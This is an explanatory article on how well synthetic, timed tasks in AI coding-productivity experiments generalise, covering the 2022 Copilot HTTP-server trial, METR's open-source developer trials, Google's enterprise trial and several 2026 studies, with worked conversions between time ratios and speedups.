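# External validity of synthetic tasks in AI productivity experiments

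## What a timed assignment can and cannot show

An AI productivity experiment measures how access to an AI tool changes the time people need for a piece of work, or the quality of what they produce. Many of these experiments use synthetic tasks, which are assignments that researchers write or set for the experiment instead of taking them from the participants' own jobs. People often quote the result as a single figure, such as "55.8% faster". External validity concerns whether that figure holds for anything besides the assignment that produced it.

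In a timed experiment, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to AI or no AI, then compare the average time the work takes. Random assignment spreads skill, mood and luck evenly over the two sides, on average, so a gap too large for chance must come from the AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 95 freelance programmers to write the same small program with or without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned tasks rather than people. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

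Researchers call the change in performance *uplift*. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the word is a slight misnomer, because AI sometimes makes people slower. Uplift also means little without a stated comparison. Programmers in the Copilot trial's control group could still search the internet. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had AI. Some participants used Fable 5, and the rest used Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, Anthropic. Uplift there means the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, rather than the gain over working without AI.

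### Tasks and designs

Tasks differ in who set them, which is what "synthetic" describes, and in how much existing code they involve. A greenfield task means building something new, with little or no existing code to fit, while a brownfield task means changing or extending code that already exists. The Copilot assignment was synthetic and greenfield, while the METR developers worked on real projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Synthetic tasks are often greenfield, but they don't have to be. Researchers could plant a bug in an old program and ask people who had never seen the code to find it, which would be a synthetic brownfield task. Nor is self-chosen work always brownfield to the same degree. When METR began a second trial in August 2025, developers again chose their own work, but METR (2026) recruited some of them from smaller and "more greenfield" projects.

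In a fixed-task design, every participant does the same assigned task or tasks. In an own-task design, participants bring tasks from their real work and the researchers randomize access to AI. An own-task result is at least about work that somebody wanted done. Because a fixed-task result is about an assignment, it takes a further argument to apply it to the target work, meaning the body of real work that someone wants to draw a conclusion about.

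Researchers need to specify the period as well as the kind of work they want an experiment to represent, because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR (2026), in a note on defining uplift, distinguishes "old tasks", which fill a working day before AI is available, from "new tasks", which people choose knowing they can use AI. An experiment could represent one set well and the other badly.

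### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the measured difference within the study. If half of the no-AI group secretly uses a chatbot, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of AI.

External validity is whether the measured effect holds for other people, tasks, tools, settings and times. A developer who builds a new web server in half the time with AI may save no time when fixing a rounding error in a ten-year-old payroll system.

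Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what the claim is about. A firm that measures productivity by counting pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) will record a tripling if AI merely leads its developers to split each change into three.

Randomization helps with internal validity but does nothing by itself for the other two. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), by the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, states that no study, randomized or observational, can guarantee external validity. They add that most concerns about it arise because effects differ from case to case. If AI cut the same share of time from every programming task, an experiment could use any task, including a toy one. But the greater the between-task variance, the amount by which the true effect of AI differs from one task to another, the less reliably the result from one assignment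 predicts the effect on the next.

Methodologists classify unrealistic tasks in slightly different ways. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, treat task realism mainly as a matter of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists "short artificial tasks" among the threats to external validity. Both classifications make sense, and the choice depends on the claim. Construct validity is the concern when a researcher claims that AI raises "developer productivity", because the assignment is then a measure of productivity and can be a poor one. A researcher who reports minutes saved on one assignment has measured exactly what they describe, and external validity becomes a problem only if they extend the result to other assignments.

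Tasks are one of six dimensions along which a result has to carry over. The standard list, from the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, has persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. An earlier version by Cook and Campbell, which *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* repeats for medicine, includes times, and the 2026 guidelines add the task. For a coding experiment, this gives:

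- people: freelancers, or the long-standing maintainers of a project
- tools: a 2022 code-completion assistant, or a 2026 agent that works for hours alone
- tasks: a new server, or an old bug
- outcome measures: minutes until the tests pass, or minutes until a colleague accepts the change
- settings: alone against the clock, or inside a team
- time: now, or after another year of practice with AI

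Doubts about synthetic tasks concern the third item. The other items are relevant to those doubts when they change which tasks AI helps with, as a better tool or a more experienced user may well do.

The same guidelines suggest wording that keeps a claim within its evidence by stating the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the Copilot trial, the claim would be roughly that, among freelancers hired online in May and June 2022 to write a toy web server, access to Copilot cut average completion time by an estimated 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%) compared with freelancers who had ordinary internet search. The shorter claim "AI makes programmers 55.8% faster" omits the task, uncertainty, comparison and period, and it generalizes from these freelancers to all programmers and from Copilot to all AI.

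### Reading the numbers

Even the part that survives is easy to misread. The least ambiguous way to state a result is the time ratio:

time ratio = time taken with AI ÷ time taken without it

A time ratio below 1 means AI saves time. The speedup factor is 1 divided by the ratio, and the percentage change in time is the ratio minus 1.

Among participants who finished the assignment, the Copilot group took 71.17 minutes on average and the control group took 160.89, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time. But "faster" usually refers to a rate, and "55.8% faster" would mean working at 1.558 times the control group's rate. The Copilot group worked at 2.26 times that rate, which is 126% faster. Peng and colleagues conflate the two measures when they call their result a "55.8% increase" in productivity. Becker and colleagues also use "speedup" and "slowdown" for changes in time, but they acknowledge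 in a footnote that these terms properly describe rates.

METR found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which is a time ratio of 1.19 and a speedup factor of 0.84. For the developers who returned for its later trial, METR reports "a speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time, not that developers slowed down. METR regards that trial as an unreliable signal, for reasons that bear on the choice of design below. In the fixed-task pilot, participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours.

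| Result | Change in time | Time ratio | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues: Copilot, one small program | −55.8% | 0.442 | 2.26 |
| Becker and colleagues: early-2025 tools, own projects | +19% | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| METR: returning developers, later tools | −18% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| METR: Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | −45% | 0.55 | 1.8 |

Intervals can be converted in the same way. The Copilot interval of 21% to 89% less time corresponds to speedup factors from about 1.3 to about 9. For METR's returning developers, the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, or time ratios from 0.62 to 1.09. That range includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

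Time ratios are also easier to combine than speedup factors when a working day contains several kinds of task. METR's note on defining uplift gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. AI halves the time for the pull requests but doesn't change the time for the documents, so the same work takes six hours instead of eight. The time ratio for the day is 0.75, the plain average of 1 and 0.5, and the speedup factor is 1.33. Averaging the two speedup factors, 1 and 2, would incorrectly give 1.5. The correct way to combine results across tasks is therefore to average the time ratios, weighted by how long each task takes without AI, and then convert the average to a speedup factor.

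### Why researchers set the work themselves

One reason to study a timed assignment instead of real work is that completion times are not directly comparable when two developers fix different bugs. Peng and colleagues chose a standardized task because programmers' productivity is hard to measure, and a common assignment gives times that can be compared directly. A common assignment is also easy to grade, because automatic tests can determine when each developer has finished by the same standard, without human judges who might disagree.

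Money is another reason. The Copilot trial paid each freelancer at most $160, so all 95 together received at most about $15,000. Becker and colleagues paid $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 in total. METR (2026) notes, in the write-up of a survey of technical workers, that the extra effort of finishing a task without AI grows as AI improves. Paying for those extra hours may make experiments more expensive.

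Real tasks also add noise because they vary enormously in length. With a few hundred of them, chance can put too many long ones in one group. Becker and colleagues had to ask developers to forecast the length of every task and then adjust for the forecasts. A fixed task removes this source of variation but leaves the differences between people. It also makes those differences harder to cancel out, because people who have done the assignment once are no longer new to it. Everyone in the Copilot experiment had the same task, and the confidence interval was still very wide.

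A newer reason to assign tasks is that participants who choose their own can withhold some. In METR's second own-task trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the estimate probably understates its benefit. Some developers declined to take part at all. METR listed fixed-task experiments among its possible ways forward. Assigning tasks prevents participants from withholding them, but it cannot make people sign up to work without AI. The later pilot avoided that problem by giving both groups a model.

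These conveniences make the tasks less realistic. Becker and colleagues observe that laboratory tasks are typically self-contained, need little prior familiarity and use automatic scoring. These properties make a task easy to time, but they may also make it easy for an AI. If so, the cleanest measurements will tend to overstate how much AI helps.

### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

The stakes are highest when the target work is AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the people who build it, more capable systems will arrive sooner, so AI companies and their outside evaluators want to know how large the speedup is. METR (2026) wrote in July that comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI would be the ideal evidence, but that such an experiment is very hard to run accurately.

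Much of the available evidence is self-reported. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. There is good reason to discount such answers, because developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their own task times by about 40 percentage points. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, but METR (2026) judged that the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

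For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

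A randomized experiment on a fixed research task replaces opinion with a measured time ratio, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of task. In METR's pilot, the task was to speed up a single fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training.

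## The HTTP server experiment and other short-assignment trials

The 2022 Copilot trial shows especially clearly how an estimate depends on its task, because the trial used only one task and the researchers published its full text. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) call the trial the first and most widely cited work on how AI assistants affect developer productivity, and note that it has never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Three of the trial's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot.

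### How the trial worked

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment from May 15 to June 20, 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. They advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork for experienced JavaScript programmers to do a "routine engineering task" of about an hour. They made 166 offers and 95 people accepted, of whom 45 were in the Copilot group and 50 in the control group. Those who finished had six years of coding experience on average, and most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan.

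The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video and received installation instructions. The control group used its usual resources, including the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

Each participant then followed a link that created a personal copy of a template repository, a project folder whose changes GitHub records. It held skeleton code, the task description and twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not alter. The description asked for a "toy HTTP server engine". HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request web pages. A real server listens for these requests over a network, but the toy version only had to take the text of a request and return the text of a reply. If the request named a file in a certain folder, the reply had to contain that file and the status code 200. Otherwise, the code had to be 404 for a missing file, 400 for an invalid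 request, and 405 for any method other than GET (the ordinary request to fetch something). The description also specified the layout of a correct reply, including the line breaks.

Timing started when GitHub created the participant's personal copy. GitHub ran the tests whenever the participant uploaded changes, and timing ended at the first upload that passed all twelve, without anyone having to approve the code.

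A participant earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, $120 within an hour, $80 within 90 minutes, $50 within two hours, $30 within two and a half hours, and $20 if they took longer.

### The result, and the people it leaves out

The averages of 71 and 161 minutes cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0017), although the 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%. Finishing rates were 78% with Copilot and 70% without. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points in favor of the control group to 25 in favor of Copilot.

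Part of the gap comes from four participants, all in the control group, who each took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that the result is robust to dropping them. It probably does remain significant, but the estimated saving must shrink. The 35 control finishers took about 5,630 minutes in total, and those four took more than 1,200 of them. Without the four, the control average falls below 143 minutes and the saving is at most about 50%. The pay scale may also have contributed to the long times, because participants lost no more money by going slowly after 150 minutes. The clock also kept running during meals and phone calls.

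Averaging only over people who finished could also bias the estimate. Random assignment made the original groups of 45 and 50 comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the 35 finishers in each group are. The averages leave out 10 people from the Copilot group and 15 from the control group, and the direction of any bias depends on who they were. If they were mostly slow programmers, the control group lost more of its slow members, so its average time is too low and the true saving is larger than 55.8%. If Copilot confused some people so badly that they gave up, the Copilot average covers mainly people the tool suited, and the true saving is smaller. If the dropouts accepted the contract but never seriously started, leaving them out does little harm.

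One remedy is to rank everyone who didn't finish as slower than everyone who did, and compare the medians of the full groups. More than half of each group finished, so both medians can be calculated. This still treats giving up as slowness, but it keeps the randomized groups intact.

Five people assigned to use Copilot never finished signing up for it and started the task without it. Counting them in the Copilot group preserves the randomization but probably pulls the estimated effect toward zero.

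Peng and colleagues acknowledged most of the limits on generalizing from their experiment. They wrote that they had not studied developers collaborating on large projects or examined code quality, and that benefits may vary across tasks and programming languages. A page later, though, they noted that US workers in computer and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and that a 55.8% productivity gain across that population would have a notable effect on GDP. They stated this conditionally, but nothing in the experiment supports the premise that the whole population would gain that much.

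### Why this assignment may have suited Copilot

GitHub announced the result in September 2022, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shared it on the forum LessWrong in *Linkpost* (2022). In a comment there, Erich Grunewald said he expected the result to be an upper bound on Copilot's productivity boost, for three reasons. Writing an HTTP server is a common, clearly defined task with many examples online. JavaScript is popular, so Copilot's model had plenty of it to learn from. And most programmers spend most days changing and fixing existing code, which takes more reading and thinking and less typing than building something new.

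The clear task definition probably contributed a lot to the measured speedup. In an ordinary job, part of the time goes to finding out what people want, and a code-completion tool can't shorten that part. Suppose a change takes an hour of clarifying and an hour of coding. An assistant that halves the coding time saves 25% of the total, but if the programmer starts with a complete specification, only the coding remains and the same assistant saves 50%. The trial also favored Copilot in particular, because the full task description was a comment in the file where participants were to write their code. Copilot bases its suggestions on the surrounding text, so its users got a carefully written prompt without having to write one.

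The effect of public examples is harder to assess because they helped both groups. The 2022 version of Copilot used OpenAI's Codex. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) notes that Codex had trained on 54 million GitHub repositories and that its first attempt at programming problems it had not seen was fully correct 29% of the time. Such a model is much more useful on a problem that resembles thousands of programs in its training data than on an unusual one. But the control group could find the same programs with a search engine, so exposure in training raises the measured gain only to the extent that Copilot delivered a known solution faster than a person could find and adapt it. The popularity of JavaScript also helped both groups, since it meant more training data for the model and more answers on Stack Overflow.

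Another commenter, Tao Lin, wrote that he got far more value from Copilot on JavaScript HTTP servers than on other programs. He also asked how long the task would have taken with one of the many tools that serve files without programming. Someone who needs a basic file server at work will usually install one, so the 161-minute baseline measures how long it takes to write by hand a program that people seldom write that way.

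Julian Bradshaw questioned Grunewald's point about existing code. In his experience, Copilot was best at extending things, because the file gave it context, and when it started from scratch it soon went in directions he didn't want. He added that much of its benefit came from very small suggestions, such as the rest of a loop, which occur in both kinds of work. Grunewald then restated his claim in terms of lines of code added or modified per hour of labor. That is a better variable than "new" versus "existing" because anyone can measure it on any task. It is high for a toy server and close to zero for a day spent tracing a fault that needs a two-line fix.

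Nobody had to read the server code afterwards either, so the experiment's timings leave out any extra time it takes to review or change AI-assisted code. That extra time isn't always large. For example, when Borg and colleagues had developers extend code that other people had written with or without AI, they found no significant difference in how long it took.

### Was it an upper bound?

Several features of the trial may have reduced the measured time saving. The Copilot users had one minute of training on a tool that most people could not yet get, and the model was weak by later standards. The control group could use anything on the internet. A practiced user with a better model might have saved more than 55.8% of the time on the same toy server.

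So "upper bound" should be read more narrowly, to mean that Copilot in 2022 saved its users less time on average in their ordinary programming than on this assignment. That seems likely. Kokotajlo himself wanted many more independent experiments before taking the result very seriously, citing publication bias and the easiness of the task. He also linked to a Google comparison involving more than 10,000 of its developers, in which single-line AI completion cut the time between builds and tests by 6%. This is weak evidence about Copilot, because Google's tool did less and the comparison measured a different outcome, but it does come from daily work.

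The claim does not set a limit on what later tools can do. A current coding agent could probably write the whole toy server from its description in one attempt, leaving a participant little to do except read the instructions and upload the result. Rerunning the trial now would probably produce a number higher than 55.8%, but it would be even weaker evidence about the rest of a programmer's job.

Another trial of short, common, well-specified tasks found no large gain, which suggests that the features on Grunewald's list are not enough to produce one. Vaithilingam and colleagues also tested the early Copilot. Their 24 participants, nearly all university students, wrote Python programs to delete two columns from a data file, collect the links on a web page, or draw a chart. Each person did one task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, a conventional tool that completes one word at a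 time, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. The tasks used a popular language, came with complete instructions and did not involve existing code. The average time was 9:18 with Copilot and 10:23 with IntelliSense, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.53).

The saving of about a minute excludes failed attempts, of which there were five with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. If each failure counts as a full 20 minutes, the saving nearly disappears. Three of the five Copilot failures began with incorrect suggestions that led participants into long debugging. A common, fully specified task therefore isn't enough for a large gain, because the suggestions also have to be correct or contain errors that the user can spot quickly.

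The two trials don't flatly contradict each other. In the student experiment, the p-value of 0.53 on a difference of 65 seconds implies a 95% interval from roughly two and a half minutes slower with Copilot to four and a half minutes faster, or from 23% more time to 44% less. This interval overlaps with the lower part of the interval from the HTTP server trial. Still, the student experiment alone would give readers a very different impression of Copilot than the HTTP server trial.

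Nineteen of the 24 students still preferred Copilot. Participants' impressions also differed from measured performance in the HTTP server trial. Both groups estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, well below the measured effect, although the control group had only watched a demonstration video. The developers Becker and colleagues studied three years later overestimated AI's effect on their productivity.

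### Other assignments, other numbers

Two more early experiments found clear gains on Python exercises. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024) had 24 programmers use Copilot, a chat interface to the older model GPT-3, or only a web browser. Both AI tools significantly raised output. The sample was as small as in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study, but the measures included requirements completed per minute, which counts partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail measure. Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 participants did algorithmic exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot. They had two weeks of training with the tool, so unfamiliarity was less of a handicap, and those less proficient in Python gained the most.

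Google's trial is the most informative comparison, because its designers started from the HTTP server task and tried to make it more realistic. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) wanted an "enterprise-grade" assignment that resembled what Google's developers regularly do. Participants received a half-built change of ten files and 474 lines. They had to add a service to log messages from a fictitious product to Google's internal storage, and update the build and test files to match. As in the Copilot trial, the task was complete when all tests passed. In the summer of 2024, 96 full-time Google engineers took part, half with three AI features switched on: code completion, automatic adjustment of pasted code, and code edits from plain-language requests. All were trained on the features beforehand.

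The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. Only the unadjusted difference was statistically significant.

Paradis and colleagues think the most likely reason their estimate is so much lower than 55.8% is the participants, since freelancers on Upwork vary much more in experience than Google engineers do. Peng and colleagues did find larger gains among less experienced programmers, with borderline evidence (p = 0.06). But at Google, senior engineers gained slightly more, if anything, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The change of task seems at least as plausible an explanation. Google's engineers had to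 learn unfamiliar code and follow internal conventions, and there were no worked examples online of how to log to Google's private storage. Because the participants, tools and task all differed between the two trials, we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap between 21% and 40%.

Paradis and colleagues don't regard their task as fully realistic. They had to keep it under three hours, and they say that real work "often has no obvious nor definitive solution."

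### Fixed tasks in 2026

Later experiments use better models but often the same format. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons of programming with and without AI still cover few tasks and outcomes. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the literature as "still dominated by individual-developer greenfield experiments".

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of learning, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a lesser-known Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce complete, correct solutions to both tasks. The difference in completion time between the two groups was small and not significant (p = 0.39), although the HTTP server trial would suggest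 that the AI group should finish far sooner.

In a pilot with 20 people and the same two tasks, the AI group was significantly faster (p = 0.03), and 90% of it finished within the 35-minute limit, against 60% of the others. Screen recordings showed people without AI getting stuck on basic Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text or handling errors. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study Trio, so they added hints on those points to the instructions for the main study, and the significant speedup disappeared. AI had helped in the pilot partly by reminding people of syntax, which a help sheet could also do. Results from 20 people are noisy, and the hints may not explain the whole change, but a few lines of instructions may have determined whether the experiment found a large speedup.

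How people used the assistant also made a difference. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings survived, only 16 asked it to write code, while 21 asked it to explain things. Some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions, though the median time for the whole task was 19 minutes. The four who delegated everything averaged 19.5 minutes, and the four who kept asking the AI to find their errors averaged 31. Participants were told to work as fast as possible but received a flat $150. The 2022 freelancers could earn eight times as much for finishing quickly as for finishing slowly, which gave them more reason to accept whatever Copilot suggested and move on.

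| Trial | Tool | Finished with AI | Finished without | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022 Copilot | 35 of 45 | 35 of 50 | −55.8% |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 2022 Copilot | 19 of 24 | 22 of 24 | −10%, not significant |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 47 of 48 | 46 of 48 | −16% (−21% adjusted) |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 | no significant difference |

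Four people without AI in the Trio experiment ran out of time, and it is unknown how much longer they would have needed. The comparison of times in the last column therefore probably understates how much time AI saved.

Keeping the control group away from AI has also become difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite explicit warnings. If AI halves the time for a task and 35% of the control group uses it, the control group's average time falls to 82.5% of what it would be without AI, and the measured saving is 39% instead of 50%. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Peng and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because ChatGPT came out five months after their trial ended.

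*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes a trial in which 62 participants with AI and 14 without it worked on Python and Java tasks with a 25-minute limit. It reports higher completion rates with AI on every subtask, but the size of the advantage is hard to estimate precisely with only 14 people in the comparison group.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), like METR's fixed-task pilot, had no group without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent that edited their code directly or a restricted chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students had to build a web game called "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe invented for the study, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Those using the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. An agent can therefore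 produce a gain without an exact solution in its training data, although tic-tac-toe is such a common exercise that this was a familiar kind of problem.

Unlike the other trials here, Balepur and colleagues then had the same people extend the program they had just submitted. Everyone got 20 minutes and the restricted chatbot to add a new way of winning, colored symbols and a reset button. Only 16% said afterwards that they had expected this task. The agent group started from better code but understood it less well, as a quiz had shown. These two effects roughly canceled out, and the agent group did not do significantly better on the extension than the students who had written most of their code themselves.

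## Existing codebases and the people who know them

In most of the trials above, participants wrote a standalone program. Developers who change existing software have to read it first. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) cite earlier estimates that developers spend 52% to 70% of their time understanding code before they modify it.

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop rounds sales tax incorrectly. The developer first has to find where the program calculates tax, which may happen in three places spread over thousands of files. The repair should use the rounding function the rest of the program uses, because a second one would soon diverge from it. The developer also has to check that nothing else depended on the old behavior, such as a monthly export to the accounts department. Some of the relevant knowledge may not be in the files. An odd-looking line may exist only because one large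 customer still runs software from 2009. The person who added the line remembers this, but an AI tool with only the code to go on would take the line for a mistake.

AI can shorten several of these steps because it searches and reads much faster than a person, but it can also lengthen them if the developer has to explain the background first and look for unwanted changes afterwards.

### Size, age and familiarity

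People often attribute such difficulties to "mature codebases", a phrase that combines the size of the code, its age and the developer's familiarity with it. Size affects how much a person or a model has to search. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a large project it has to pick out the relevant files and may miss some. Age matters because code accumulates exceptions, old interfaces and decisions whose reasons no one remembers.

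A codebase's size, its age and a developer's familiarity with it often don't go together. Among the projects in METR's early-2025 trial, the search tool trieve was two years old and had about 800,000 lines of code, while the testing library Hypothesis was twelve years old and had about 100,000. Familiarity doesn't follow from size or age either, since a new employee may know none of a million-line codebase, while someone who wrote a script a week ago knows all of it.

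Familiarity with a codebase can change the measured effect of AI even if the AI performs equally well for everyone, because it changes how long the work takes without AI. Suppose a newcomer needs 100 minutes to make a change, mostly to find the right place in the code, and 50 minutes with AI. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.5. A maintainer who knows where to look makes the same change in 40 minutes without AI. If prompting the AI and correcting its output also takes the maintainer 50 minutes, the ratio is 1.25.

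But the maintainer may also be better at using AI. The case study *One Developer Is All You Need* describes an engineer with four years' experience of a Brazilian bank's systems who used AI agents to deliver five features in half the planned time. Undocumented agreements between older systems caused the most rework. The study identifies the engineer's institutional knowledge as a condition of success because it allowed the engineer to write precise specifications and catch errors. This is weak evidence about speed, since the study had no control group and the engineer was also one of its researchers, but it shows why theory alone can't settle whether familiarity raises or lowers the time ratio.

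### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues studied developers for whom all three variables were high. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects were ten years old on average. Their average size was 1.1 million lines, but the median was roughly 350,000, and the average is much higher largely because of the JavaScript library stdlib, which had 8 million.

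Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split large items into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. When it was forbidden, they could still use search engines. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search and edit files, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, and the researchers gave everyone a short training session.

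Developers usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change to their project, where another developer typically reviewed it, and reported how long they worked before and after the review.

Each developer worked under both conditions, which largely cancels out differences in skill. To adjust for differences between the tasks, the researchers used the forecasts in a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)

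Here the variable AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and e raised to the power b is the ratio of time with AI allowed to time without it. The estimated ratio was 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Comparing the raw averages gives 34% longer, but the 136 AI-allowed tasks were by chance somewhat bigger than the 110 others, with average forecasts of 116 minutes and 106 minutes.

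Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. But the interval treats the tasks as independent, even though they came from only 16 people. If the effect of AI differs a lot between developers, the interval is too narrow for maintainers in general.

The developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time instead. The developers forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts still correlated fairly well with actual task times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. So they had some sense of where AI would help more, but they overestimated how much it would help overall.

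### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, unclear evidence on nine, and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to test many subgroups reliably, and the support for the five likely causes varies a lot.

The forecasts are direct evidence of overoptimism, which explains why people kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to stop.

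There is also fairly direct evidence that the AI's reliability was low. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In the recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

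The evidence on familiarity is moderate but indirect. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers more on types of task they rated themselves as experienced in, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that AI had saved three hours on them. METR has the ratings only for the later half of the work. All participants knew their codebases well, so the trial could not compare them with newcomers, and the researchers extend the finding from types of task to codebases by analogy.

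The evidence for size and complexity is weaker because it comes mainly from what developers said. Some reported that the AI edited unrelated parts of large files or introduced as many errors as it fixed. Splitting the results by project size would not resolve this, because each project had only one or two participants, so any difference between projects could be due to the people working on them.

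The evidence on implicit knowledge is also qualitative. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. Another described a line that had to stay for backwards compatibility, for reasons that were hard to explain to the model. Undocumented knowledge of this kind is probably the main reason a project's age matters, but the researchers did not measure how much of it each task required.

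The other fifteen candidates mostly concern the experiment itself or the way people used the tools:

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because of the trial | Some said so, but normal users slowed down similarly | Unclear |
| Tasks were unusual | Ordinary work, but on the short side | Unclear |
| AI led developers to do more per task | 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but those who reported doing more slowed down less | Unclear |
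| Order of work | Developers chose the order after the coin flip | Unclear |
| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Unclear |
| First drafts were worse | 15 minutes of work after review with AI, 9 without, not significant | Unclear |
| Developers lacked AI skills | No clear improvement over 50 hours of Cursor use | Unclear |
| Waiting for the AI | About 4% of working time | Unclear |
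| Developers used too little AI computation | Many parallel attempts might have worked better | Unclear |
| Unfamiliar editor | 24% slowdown among people who used similar editors throughout | Unlikely |
| Cheating or too little AI use | AI use in 3 of 54 recorded no-AI tasks | Unlikely |
| Unfinished tasks | 21% slowdown among developers who finished everything | Unlikely |
| Choice of time measure | Recording lengths gave a similar result | Unlikely |
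| Choice of statistical method | Other methods gave similar results | Unlikely |
| Outdated models | Mostly leading models of the time | Unlikely |

The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, which complicates the result on AI skills. The tool may take a long time to master, this developer may have become worse at working without AI, or the speedup may be due to chance.

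### One maintainer and a million lines

Seventeen of the tasks that Becker and colleagues analyzed came from jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. It has about a million lines of code and one active maintainer, who took it over in 2012.

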